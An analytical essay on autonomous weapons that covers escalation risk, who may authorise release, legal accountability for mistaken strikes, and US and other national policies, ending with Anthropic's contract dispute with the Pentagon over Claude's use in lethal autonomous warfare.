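The main argument for reserving release authority to senior commanders is that a release could cause escalation that political leaders did not order. Escalation is accidental if it results from something nobody intended, such as a weapon attacking the wrong ship. It is inadvertent if people do what they intended but fail to foresee that the other side will treat it as a serious step. A senior commander is more likely than a battalion commander to foresee the other side's reaction. Seniority does much less to prevent accidents, because the rank of the person who authorises release does not affect whether the weapon can tell two ships apart.

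The best-known experiment on this subject is a wargame by RAND, an American research institute, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). It simulated a conflict involving crewed and uncrewed forces, in which players could choose how autonomously their systems acted. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed the autonomy settings to signal resolve and commitment. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

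If a battalion commander switches some drones to an autonomous mode because jamming has made their links unreliable, the other side may detect the change and mistake it for a political decision to prepare for an attack. During a crisis, before any fighting has begun, this risk is a strong reason to keep the choice of mode at a senior level. The risk matters much less once two armies are fighting along a whole front.

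RAND called its report exploratory and recommended games with other scenarios. A wargame can reveal a way for a crisis to go wrong, but one game provides little evidence of how likely that is. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Yuna Wong, the lead author of the wargame report, says that a good game raises questions and leads to insights the players had not thought of. The 2020 game did this by identifying a plausible danger.

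The game by Lamparth and colleagues had more teams. In its second stage, the president used the AI-enabled weapon whatever the teams had advised, and a misfire caused casualties among the Chinese militia. Teams that had chosen aggressive actions in the first stage did so again 94% of the time. Even teams that had begun with calming measures then chose aggressive actions 65% of the time. But every team experienced the misfire, and without a comparison group we cannot tell how much of this aggression it caused. The organisers did vary China's behaviour, and the teams' choices changed significantly with it.

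CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of "flash wars", in which the speed of autonomous weapons contributes to unplanned escalation. A separate RAND study for the US Air Force found that individual technologies usually contribute to failures of deterrence but are seldom the main cause. According to the study, the risk is greatest when several technologies together aggravate familiar causes of conflict. Autonomous weapons may therefore be most dangerous in a crisis that is already tense for other reasons, when leaders also have poor information and little time.

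### How high should the authority be?

Senior control has drawbacks even when escalation is a real risk. A division that had to approve every launch could face a queue like that of a person reviewing targets for many weapons. If its brigades sent 20 requests an hour and its staff could handle 12, a request made after three hours would wait two hours. The staff would then be tempted to rush, or the brigades would have to manage without the weapons. Similarly, in 2003 the Air Force insisted on authorising every Patriot launch, which largely took the system out of the Iraq War.

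The jamming that makes an autonomous weapon useful may also cut the unit off from the headquarters that must approve the launch. If only a division can authorise release, the unit may be unable to use the weapon when it is most needed.

A senior officer can also approve a strike without knowing much about the target. The strike on the school at Minab was part of a centrally planned campaign, and its planners relied on an outdated record. Breaking Defense, reporting on a wargame about a South China Sea crisis in which both sides had large uncrewed forces, notes that remote control sharply limits what operators can perceive even when the link is working. A general who relies on those operators' reports will usually know even less.

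Local commanders have different weaknesses. Deveraux argues that less certainty about targets is acceptable when the enemy is overrunning a position than when planners choose an area in advance. That is understandable, but it means a battalion commander with full release authority might apply the loosest standard under the greatest pressure. The commander may also not know that a neighbouring unit has moved into the search area, or that diplomats are close to agreeing a ceasefire.

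These problems are easier to manage if different levels of command make different parts of the decision, as they already do for scatterable mines. Political leaders or a combatant commander could decide whether units may use autonomous modes in the theatre, and forbid those modes near a neutral border. A division could set the permitted areas, target classes and maximum search time, since it knows where other units are and has the lawyers and intelligence staff to assess the risk to civilians. A battalion could then decide whether to launch within those limits, after a final check of the area similar to the 30-minute warning for a minefield.

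If a unit loses contact, its delegated authority to launch should expire after a fixed time. A battalion might keep that authority for six hours after its last message from the division, and after that launch only in self-defence. The battalion could then still use the weapon during a short period of jamming, but there would be a limit on how long it could keep launching weapons to search for targets if it had not heard about a ceasefire. Each weapon's search would also have to end by the six-hour deadline, because a weapon launched in the last minute could otherwise keep searching long after the authority to launch it had expired.

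## Who answers for a wrongful or mistaken attack?

Suppose an army's weapon destroys a civilian bus on a road near the front and kills 20 passengers. The enemy has been moving troops along the same road, and nobody in the army wanted to kill civilians. The victims' families may want punishment, compensation or an explanation, and the law treats these separately. A court can punish a person only for a crime, but a state owes reparation if it broke the law of war, even if none of its soldiers is guilty.

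It is also possible that nobody acted unlawfully. Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, discusses the scholar Kevin Jon Heller's example of a soldier who attacks a vehicle in the genuine belief that it is an enemy tank. The soldier has made a mistake but not committed a war crime. If the army that hit the bus had taken every feasible precaution, international law would not oblige it to pay the families anything. This was true long before autonomous weapons, but they could make such cases more common, because software makes more of the choices and courts cannot convict it.

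### What does a prosecutor have to prove?

The main rule is Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC). Unless another provision sets a different standard, a person is guilty only if they acted with "intent and knowledge". For a consequence such as the passengers' deaths, this means the person meant to cause it or was aware it would happen "in the ordinary course of events". In the 2014 appeal of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the ICC's judges read those words as requiring virtual certainty. A commander who knew only that the weapon might hit a bus would probably escape conviction at the ICC.

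As the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof explains in *War Torts* (2016), the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted a lower standard, recklessness, which means knowing that something may happen and going ahead anyway. A commander who sent a weapon that could not tell buses from tanks into a crowded town could be guilty under that standard. Ordinary carelessness usually leads to military discipline at most, although Crootof notes that Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow convictions for war crimes committed negligently.

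A prosecutor must show that someone's decision helped cause the deaths. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) points out that the prosecutor must also connect the deaths to that person's intent, knowledge or recklessness, which is hard if the weapon misread its sensors or malfunctioned.

What a commander knew can depend heavily on the weapon's error rate and how many civilian vehicles it examined. In the earlier example, a weapon searching for 10 tanks attacked four civilian vehicles on average. A commander who knew the error rate and the traffic would have been almost certain that it would hit at least one. That might satisfy even the ICC's standard of knowledge, although the defence would argue that the commander never directed an attack at civilians. If the commander left the road out of the search area, so that the weapon examined only 20 civilian vehicles,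 the chance of hitting at least one would fall to about 18%, and the commander would know only that there was a risk.

If an army launches 1,000 weapons, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying a bus, the chance that at least one will do so is about 63%. Headquarters can foresee this, but the commander who launched the weapon that hit the bus had good reason to think it would not. A prosecutor who must prove what one person knew about one attack therefore has little evidence to use.

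### Is a weapon like a subordinate?

Commanders can be guilty of crimes they did not order. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if the crimes result from the commander's failure to control those forces properly. This applies only if the commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them or to refer them for investigation and prosecution.

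Article 28 applies as usual if a drone operator deliberately attacks the bus and the commander covers it up. But if the operator is innocent and the weapon selected the bus as a target, Crootof finds that hardly any of the article's elements are met. No subordinate has committed a crime, because software cannot form criminal intent. Effective control includes the ability to prevent and punish, but a commander cannot punish a weapon and may be unable to stop one that acts faster than people can.

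It is also difficult to show that a commander knew enough to be held responsible. The Yugoslavia tribunal required information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. Knowing only that autonomous weapons can fail would not meet this test, just as knowing only that soldiers sometimes commit crimes does not. Human Rights Watch (2015) asked whether an unlawful attack by one robot would put commanders on notice about only that robot, or about every robot with the same programming. It makes more sense to include every robot with the same programming, because copies of a program share its faults. But commanders can learn of a fault in another unit's weapon only if somebody reports it, which is a good argument for Deveraux's proposed database of mishaps.

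Article 28's "should have known" standard makes a commander's knowledge easier to prove, but the doctrine still requires an underlying crime, which is missing here. Some lawyers would therefore change the doctrine to hold commanders responsible for a weapon's foreseeable violations much as they are for a soldier's. Crootof objects that this would make negligence a war crime. Fatal accidents are so common in war that nearly every commander could then face charges, and prosecutors would seem to be choosing defendants for political reasons.

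This is a good objection to jailing commanders for ordinary carelessness. It is a much weaker objection to jailing a commander who has read three reports that the weapon confuses buses with troop carriers and sends it out again unchanged. That is recklessness, and a court whose law accepts recklessness can punish it without a new theory about machines as subordinates. For such cases, widening the ICC's mental standard to include recklessness might achieve more than rewriting command responsibility.

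### The bus under each deployment model

Under the veto model, a gun guarding a base might classify an approaching bus as an attack and fire because the operator does not stop it in time. The operator is easy to blame, and Bo expects criminal cases to focus increasingly on failures to supervise or intervene. But the operator may have had only seconds, so the commander who left the gun in automatic mode beside a public road is probably more to blame.

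Bo warns that courts may blame the wrong person. Studies of aviation accidents found that responsibility stayed with the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying. Responsibility also fell on the safety driver after an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the driver, who police said had been watching a television show, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

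Under the terminal guidance model, responsibility depends on what the pilot marked. If the pilot marked the bus, investigators can ask why and whether it was an honest mistake. If the pilot marked an army truck and the tracker switched to the bus after the link failed, the pilot may have done nothing wrong. Investigators would need to know whether the developer had seen this fault in tests, whether anyone told the unit, and whether the commander could have used a drone that the pilot controlled until impact.

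Area authorisation makes it easy to identify the responsible commander, whose name is on the order, but hard to prove the commander guilty, because nobody chose the individual target. Planners estimated the traffic, intelligence staff described the target class, and engineers measured the error rate, so a commander who relied on them may have made a reasonable decision with bad information. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that troops used for a time but that had returned to purely civilian use before the strike. If the planners had set the weapon to look for that bus, it would have found exactly what they described, and the fault would lie with whoever failed to update or cancel the order.

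The one-to-many model spreads the decision among the most people. A reviewer approves the attack on the bus as one of 150 proposals in an hour, using a record someone else compiled and working at a pace a commander set. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how this happens in ordinary air strikes. The analyst feels that the commander pushed for an unrealistic casualty estimate, the commander trusts the estimate, and both can blame faulty intelligence. The commander who set the pace may be most at fault, despite never having seen the bus. After the strike on the school in Minab, the public could not learn who had approved it.

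Developers and weapons reviewers are further from the attack under every model. An engineer who deliberately programmed the weapon to attack buses would be guilty, but one who missed a fault almost certainly would not. Bo also cites the legal scholar Paola Gaeta's suggestion that reviewers could be criminally responsible for failing to determine that a weapon is illegal. Civil claims against manufacturers do not require criminal intent, as the blog Rethinking SLIC points out. But since a Supreme Court ruling in 1988, American manufacturers have had a defence against many design-fault claims if they followed government-approved specifications and warned the government of dangers they knew about. Human Rights Watch concluded that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees adequate accountability.

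### The responsibility gap

This problem is usually called the "responsibility gap", a name the philosopher Andreas Matthias gave it in 2004. We normally hold a machine's maker or user responsible because they control it. Matthias argued that this no longer works for machines that learn, since nobody can fully predict what such machines will do, and it is unfair to blame people for what they could neither predict nor control.

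Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon would sometimes choose badly, the commander did not choose the target, and the weapon cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. Sparrow believed that a just war requires someone to answer for wrongful deaths, so he concluded that armies should not develop or use weapons for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

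The argument is strongest for a machine whose behavior nobody can foresee even roughly. Most of the weapons discussed so far compare sensor readings with a profile that people chose, and testers can measure how often the weapons make mistakes. If a commander knows that a weapon misidentifies 1% of civilian vehicles, it hardly matters that nobody can predict which ones.

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) therefore places responsibility on the people who accept the risk. If political leaders or commanders knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable and deployed it anyway, they are morally responsible for the unjust harm it causes. This reply is convincing when the risk was unreasonable. If the commander took a small risk for a good reason, and took every precaution, we can still expect the commander to explain what happened to the bus and apologize, but it would be wrong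 to punish the commander as a criminal.

Seumas Miller also argues that designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share the responsibility. That fits the bus well, since such an attack usually follows mistakes by several people. However, people who share responsibility may each feel that very little of it is theirs. Giving each of them a specific duty that investigators can check would help. For example, developers could be required to disclose every known error, and planners to record how they estimated the traffic. Corn has proposed "procurement responsibility", under which the officials who acquire a weapon would answer for failures they should have foreseen when they reviewed it.

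Heller accepts that there is an accountability gap but thinks it matters only if it is larger than the one for human soldiers. Bo replies that armies could do more to prevent and investigate human mistakes, so the existing gap is a poor standard. Bo is right that weak accountability for soldiers does not justify weak accountability for machines. But Heller's comparison is relevant to a proposed ban, because a weapon that killed far fewer civilians would be worth having even if nobody could be punished for its rare mistakes.

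### Making the state pay

A state can be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do. Crootof argues that an autonomous weapon's actions also count as the actions of the state that fields it, whether we compare the weapon to a missile or to a soldier. A state that commits a wrongful act must make full reparation. For deaths, which it cannot undo, it would owe compensation and perhaps an apology.

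Victims' families might receive nothing in practice. They would have to show that the attack was unlawful, and Lawfare's *The Case for War Torts* explains that the law of state responsibility gives individual victims no right to compensation. Their government would therefore have to take up the case, and the International Court of Justice could hear it only if both states had accepted its jurisdiction. According to Crootof, only 72 of the 193 United Nations members had accepted the court's jurisdiction in general in 2016, and the United States, Russia, China and France had not. Iran sued the United States in that court over the 290 people who died on Iran Air 655. The United States disputed the court's jurisdiction, then agreed in 1996 to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting fault.

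In 2016, Crootof proposed a new category of "war torts". A tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. States would be strictly liable for serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons, so nobody would need to prove that an engineer or officer had been careless. Domestic law often applies strict liability to dangerous but useful activities, such as blasting with explosives. Even careful users must pay for the damage, which gives them a reason to do the activity less often.

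The example of the 10 tanks shows how this could affect a commander's plans. If the state had to pay $1 million for each civilian vehicle hit, the one-hour search would cost it $4 million on average. The three-hour search would cost $12 million without destroying any more tanks. Leaving the road out of the search area would reduce the expected cost to $200,000. The army would have a financial reason to make the safer choice even if no court examined the commander's state of mind.

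Strict liability that applied only to autonomous weapons would also encourage armies to avoid it by having a person approve each target in a few seconds, which would do little to protect the bus. The broader version in Crootof's *War Torts* (2022) would avoid this problem because states would pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in armed conflict. It would also cover honest mistakes, for which, Crootof notes, nobody is currently liable.

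The broader version is fairer to the passengers, whose families suffer the same loss whether or not the attack was lawful. But it would be far more expensive, and few states are likely to volunteer for it. A rich state might also come to treat the payments as an ordinary cost of war, so compensation cannot replace criminal punishment for people who attack civilians deliberately or recklessly. Voluntary payments do have some precedent. Crootof cites a report that the United States paid about $32 million to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and spring 2007.

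### Should control mean that a commander can still answer?

Compensation does not settle how much control a commander should have. Campaigners and many states want to require "meaningful human control" over weapons, but they disagree about what the phrase means. In *Command Responsibility* (2021), Matthew Miller, a US Army lawyer, proposes defining it as the control a commander needs to carry out the legal duties of command. Miller concludes that commanders must be able to understand what the weapon can and cannot do, limit at least when and where it operates, and investigate effectively if it does something unexpected.

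A commander may need more control over a weapon in harder conditions. Matthew Miller imagines an anti-tank weapon that makes slightly more false identifications than a person would. A commander might let it search a road far from any town and use roadblocks to keep civilians away. Closer to a town, the commander might need to mark buildings that it may not attack or have a person supervise it. If the mission is lawful only with supervision, the commander must be able to set the weapon to break off its attack if it loses its link to the supervisor.

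Matthew Miller's proposal gives engineers and commanders a practical goal and makes ignorance a poor excuse. A general who gave a brigade misleading figures about the weapon's reliability could be at fault even if the brigade commander was not. The proposal also reverses the usual argument of campaigners such as Stop Killer Robots, which insists in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Miller starts with accountability and works out how much control it requires.

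But a commander could meet all three requirements and still not be guilty when the weapon hits the bus. Crootof makes this objection to meaningful human control in general, since a well-informed person can use a well-tested weapon and still get a terrible result. Matthew Miller accepts that the first unforeseeable failure may leave nobody criminally liable, but thinks this can happen only once, because afterwards the commander knows about it. That is too optimistic, because a weapon that has mistaken a bus for a troop carrier may later mistake an ambulance for one, and a software update may introduce a new fault.

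Being able to blame someone afterwards would also not save the passengers. The proposal would allow a weapon to search for an hour without a communications link if the commander had set suitable limits, and nobody could stop it when the bus appeared. The proposal works better as a minimum condition than as a full definition of control. An army should not use a weapon if it could not investigate a failure well enough to know who was responsible, but a weapon that passes this test may still be too dangerous to use on a particular road.

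### What would an investigator need?

The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado in 2003 could compare what the Patriot's screen had shown with what the aircraft was doing. An investigator of the bus attack would need comparable records:

- the order, with the permitted area, period and target class, and the names of those who wrote and approved it;
- the information they had at the time, including test results, earlier incidents, traffic estimates and any conditions from the weapons review;
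- the exact version of the software and the target profile, since a later update might behave differently;
- the sensor images from before and after the weapon selected the bus, and how it classified what it saw;
- a timed log of the communications link, what appeared on the operator's screen, and what the operator did.

The most useful images of an attack may no longer exist. A drone that crashes into its target usually destroys its own memory, and if it has lost its link, it cannot transmit the images first. The army would then have only the records from before the link failed, plus whatever another aircraft or a witness filmed.

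Even a complete recording might not explain why the software chose the bus. Crootof warns that programs can be too complex for anyone to find the answer by reading the code. Matthew Miller considers explainable software essential for this reason. Without it, commanders might have to severely restrict the weapon or stop using it after an unforeseen failure. Investigators could still run the same version on pictures of many other buses. If it misidentified most of them, the software would have a general fault that testers should probably have caught.

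An explanation of the software is most useful for preventing another attack. To decide criminal guilt, a court needs to know what people knew and did, so an email warning the commander about buses could matter more than anything inside the program.

States have discussed some of these needs in Geneva. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December of that year, would require them to maintain effective ways to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law of war. The July 2026 draft also included requirements for traceability and explainability, according to the ICRC. But a state might still keep the most important evidence secret. In a United Nations transcript from September 2026, Turkey's delegate said that nothing in the text should require states to share source code or training data.

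No court appears to have decided a case like that of the bus. Bo wrote in 2025 that there had been no war crimes prosecutions over autonomous weapons or other AI-enabled targeting systems. Prosecutions for unlawful attacks in battle are rare with any weapon, partly because the law mainly punishes intended harm and governments are reluctant to pursue cases of unintended harm. The first judges to hear such a case will therefore have to decide basic questions, such as whether the person who "launched" the attack was the commander who sent the weapon out or someone who acted later.

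## What do national policies now permit?

Armed forces have few court rulings on autonomous weapons to guide them, so they depend heavily on their own governments' policies. A policy can be stricter than the law of war, for example by requiring a senior official to approve a weapon that the law would allow without a signature. It can also change much faster than a treaty. Most governments publish little about their policies, and the United States has published the most.

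### What does the American directive require?

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It distinguishes autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets, from semi-autonomous ones, whose targets an operator has selected.

According to Lawfare, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons determines which weapons need an extra review before development, but neither prohibits nor allows any particular type. It also doesn't require a person in the loop. Many people have misread it. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that campaigners seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside the Pentagon thought such weapons were forbidden.

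The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) centrally requires that a weapon's design allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association notes that the 2023 version again leaves this phrase undefined, which Human Rights Watch (2023) called a missed opportunity to clear up an ambiguity. A Department of Defense official described the revision as "a clarification, not a major change".

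The directive's flexible wording makes it hard to say when a weapon fails the test, although there is a case for flexibility because a ship under missile attack and a drone searching a town need different amounts of supervision. A commander who approves an hour's search of a valley has exercised some judgement, but the directive gives no way to tell whether that was enough if the valley had 400 civilian vehicles in it. The requirement also concerns the weapon's design, so a weapon that allows close supervision could meet it even if a unit later supervises it loosely. The people who use it must still act with care and follow the law of war and their rules of engagement.

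The directive requires most autonomous weapons to pass a senior review before formal development and another before fielding. Three officials must approve each time. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. In the first review, they check, among other things, that the design takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary legal review. In the second, they need evidence that operators can use the weapon lawfully and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use.

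These conditions are sensible and cover several ways a weapon can become less reliable after its first tests, but they don't include a maximum error rate. The U.S. Department of Defense asks that the risk of unintended engagements be reduced to "acceptable levels" and lets officials decide what is acceptable for each weapon.

An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, targets or expected surroundings take it outside its original approval. Commanders in the field must also get the same senior approval that an autonomous weapon would need before they modify a semi-autonomous weapon to choose its own targets.

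The deputy defense secretary can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", a phrase the directive does not define. It is unclear how often the review has restrained anyone. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. The outlet inferred that either nobody had proposed a weapon that qualified for review or such weapons had received waivers. Given the confusion inside the Pentagon, developers may also have proposed none because they believed autonomous weapons were banned. There appears to be no later public count.

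### How the directive treats each deployment model

The veto model is permitted, and its traditional uses are exempt from senior review. The exemption covers weapons that fire at "materiel" (equipment) to defend staffed bases, crewed vehicles or deployed uncrewed vehicles. For bases and crewed vehicles, the attack must also be urgent or large enough to overwhelm the defences. A gun that shoots down drones over an American base can qualify, but it would need a review if it were meant to fire at people. Crewed aircraft presumably count as materiel, so the restriction to materiel would not have ruled out Patriot targets like the Tornado.

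To qualify, the weapon must let an operator end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The directive sets no minimum time for this, so a two-second window for a veto might satisfy the wording of the definition. Reviewers could still reasonably ask whether any operator has stopped an engagement within that window in a test.

Terminal guidance needs no senior review if the weapon has no autonomous mode, because an operator has selected the target. No review is needed even if the link fails, as long as the weapon stays with that target.

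The review mainly restricts area authorisation. A weapon that searches for any member of a target class is autonomous, so it normally needs both approvals. Once it has them, the directive permits its use without anyone approving each attack or even watching. The directive excludes mines altogether, so a seabed mine like CAPTOR would seem to need no senior review, although it selects its own target.

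The directive largely permits the one-to-many model, since it does not limit how many weapons one person may supervise or how quickly that person may approve targets. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it probably does not cover a program like Maven when ordinary aircraft carry out the strikes. The Pentagon's most detailed policy on autonomy therefore gives the least guidance on the arrangement that US forces used most heavily in Iran.

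### The doctrine of April 2026

The Joint Staff's doctrine on how US forces decide what to attack, revised in April 2026, covers that arrangement more directly. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, its new chapter on the future describes a planned shift from systems in which a person starts the action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which is close to the veto model. The chapter also says that the speed of war may come to require completely autonomous systems.

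The doctrine also warns staffs against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and it holds commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their areas. It acknowledges that AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas that call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not provide those guidelines. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not published it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018.

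Any new autonomous weapon would still need the approvals in Directive 3000.09, even if a doctrine forecasts it, so the forecast's immediate effect is probably on what staffs prepare for and what developers offer them.

Asked about the change, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This seems to conflict with the directive's definition, under which a Phalanx gun in automatic mode selects and engages targets. The statement may be accurate if "AI technologies" excludes older systems that follow fixed rules. If so, it describes current AI software and gives no assurance about the next generation of weapons.

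### An overdue replacement

President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. That deadline passed on 3 September, apparently without a published replacement.

The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thinks the memo could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. The memo's general purpose is speed, and it tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It does not repeat the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment, but it does require the new directive to ensure that the military adopts AI systems that respect the chain of command.

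But the White House also requires AI systems for national security to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system's operation and results and correct it as needed. Read literally, this rule would be hard to meet for a drone that searches a valley without a communications link, because nobody can monitor or correct it in flight. Officials could reply that it is enough to inspect the results and fix the software after the mission. The new directive will have to settle which reading applies, though that could change because the memo requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year. A classified annex will cover sensitive matters, so some of the rules may never become public.

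Some senior officers have been more cautious. AP reported that Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, could imagine AI determining what to strike, but said people must first be confident that it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". Directive 3000.09 requires much the same confidence, but it is hard to decide how much testing justifies it.

### A new command for autonomous warfare

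The Pentagon is building an organisation to buy and distribute autonomous weapons while the directive that governs them is overdue. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth announced Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a single headquarters led by a four-star officer. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would have some of the powers of a military service, such as the Army or Navy.

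Under a Pentagon memo of 30 November, the Autonomous Warfare Command should reach its initial operating capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The project's leaders were to send guidance to the forces by 4 December, discuss the command's proposed powers with Congress by the end of the year, and send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act in time.

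The approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems. It does not cover who may authorise their release or how closely people must supervise them. Many of these systems may be remotely piloted, and some may be unarmed, so the command's name is a poor guide to how much autonomy its weapons will have.

The project could still affect supervision through how it chooses weapons. MeriTalk describes a letter of 19 October in which the project's leaders wrote that competitions, exercises and "combat performance" would determine which systems the military buys in quantity. They also want commanders in each region to choose their own mix. Evidence from combat is valuable because a desert range cannot reproduce an enemy's jamming. However, a weapon's combat record may include the enemy vehicles it destroyed but omit the civilian ones, especially when nobody observes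 the strikes.

The Pentagon would have to approve an autonomous weapon in the senior review, or waive that review, before trying the weapon out in combat. The directive defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, and this includes prototypes. If the project moves as fast as its leaders intend, the number of waivers will be a better sign of how US policy is changing than the command's mission statement.

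### Britain, China, Russia, Israel and Ukraine

Britain has published the most detailed rules in this comparison after the United States. In a policy statement of June 2022, its Ministry of Defence required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting the limits within which it operates. British policy therefore seems to allow area authorisation if the limits are tight enough for the circumstances.

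Britain has said that it does not have fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. What this policy excludes depends on how "autonomous" is defined. In 2011 the Ministry of Defence described an autonomous system as one capable of understanding "higher level intent and direction". Hardly any weapon could do that, so a state could renounce such systems and still field a missile that searches for its own targets.

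In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Britain might allow AI to choose targets in war, according to a one-line summary in 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*. This is weak evidence of a change in policy. If the plan is for software to propose targets that an officer must approve, the 2022 statement already allows it. Letting weapons attack targets that no person has approved would be a much bigger change in practice, although the statement's wording might permit that too.

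A Chinese government paper of December 2021 on the military use of AI calls on states to keep weapon systems under human control and ensure that people can suspend them at any time. Read literally, this would permit control by veto but rule out any weapon that continues an attack after losing its link, even one that is only following a target a person picked. That would be stricter than American policy on both terminal guidance and area authorisation. But the paper is a diplomatic statement addressed to all countries, and China has published no directive showing what its own commanders must do. In Geneva, it has also proposed a very narrow definition of a prohibited weapon.

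Russia has argued that each state should decide what form human control takes. It has mentioned an operator's ability to shut a weapon down, and limits on the weapon's targets, area and period of use. These measures resemble the limits in an area authorisation, and none requires a person to approve each target. Russia's Tyuvik drone, which uses terminal guidance, is consistent with this approach.

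The White House memo accuses America's competitors of using autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight, but it does not name them or give examples. China and Russia publish so little about their rules for using such weapons that outsiders cannot tell whether the accusation is true.

Israel has published no general policy on autonomous weapons either, so its rules must be inferred from its weapons and its statements about particular cases. Iron Dome shows that it accepts a high degree of automation against rockets. For strikes in Gaza, the Israeli military says that analysts must examine each target independently, which is an approval model, at least as stated. It has not published a minimum time for this examination, which was the main point in dispute over Lavender. Israeli industry also makes the Harpy, but building and exporting a weapon does not establish when a country's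 own forces may use it.

Ukraine's policy is easiest to see in what it buys and tests. The Ministry of Defence recommends drones with terminal guidance for procurement and says a person decides whether to use the function. The reported use of more than 10,000 Hornets suggests that Ukraine also permits area authorisation, at least behind Russian lines. Ukraine is fighting for survival and faces heavy jamming, which helps explain why its practice has moved ahead of any published rules. As a party to Additional Protocol I, it must review new weapons and take precautions whether or not it publishes a policy.

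The table sets out what these policies appear to allow. "Open" means that no clear public rule either permits or forbids the model.

| Country | Veto | Terminal guidance | Area authorisation | One-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Permitted; exempt from senior review for certain defences against equipment | Permitted without senior review | Permitted after senior review or with a waiver | No limit on the ratio or pace |
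| Britain | Permitted if human involvement suits the context | Permitted on the same condition | Apparently permitted if limits set beforehand give enough control | Open |
| China | Consistent with its stated position | Inconsistent with it once the link fails | Inconsistent with it without a working link | Open |
| Russia | Open | Open; weapons in production | Open | Open |
| Israel | In use for missile defence | Open | Open | Permitted; the military says analysts check each target |
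| Ukraine | Open | Permitted | Apparently in use | Open |

These texts alone don't show which country's policy restricts it most. China's looks the most restrictive and the United States' among the more permissive, but the American directive provides for named officials, documents and reviews that Congress or an inspector can ask about. A general promise of human control provides for none of these, and a government can reinterpret it without anyone noticing.

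### Can a supplier set the limits?

Armed forces increasingly buy AI from commercial companies, whose contracts may forbid uses that national policy allows. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had such terms with the Pentagon. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans but allowed many other sensitive uses, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis.

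Anthropic could not technically enforce the contractual limit or directly see what the military did with the model, so it depended on the military to keep its word, or on learning of a breach in some other way. The terms also applied to only one company's product, and they would probably not have restricted the use of Claude to rank targets in Maven, as long as people approved the strikes. The contract restricted weapons that choose their own targets more strictly than the directive did, but it did little to prevent a person from approving too many targets too quickly.

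The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its models without the limits. The supply chain risk label is meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on national security systems.

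Anthropic's case rested mainly on reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that the company knew its model's failures better than a customer could. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, said the company had never objected to a particular operation, and offered to help the military switch to another supplier.

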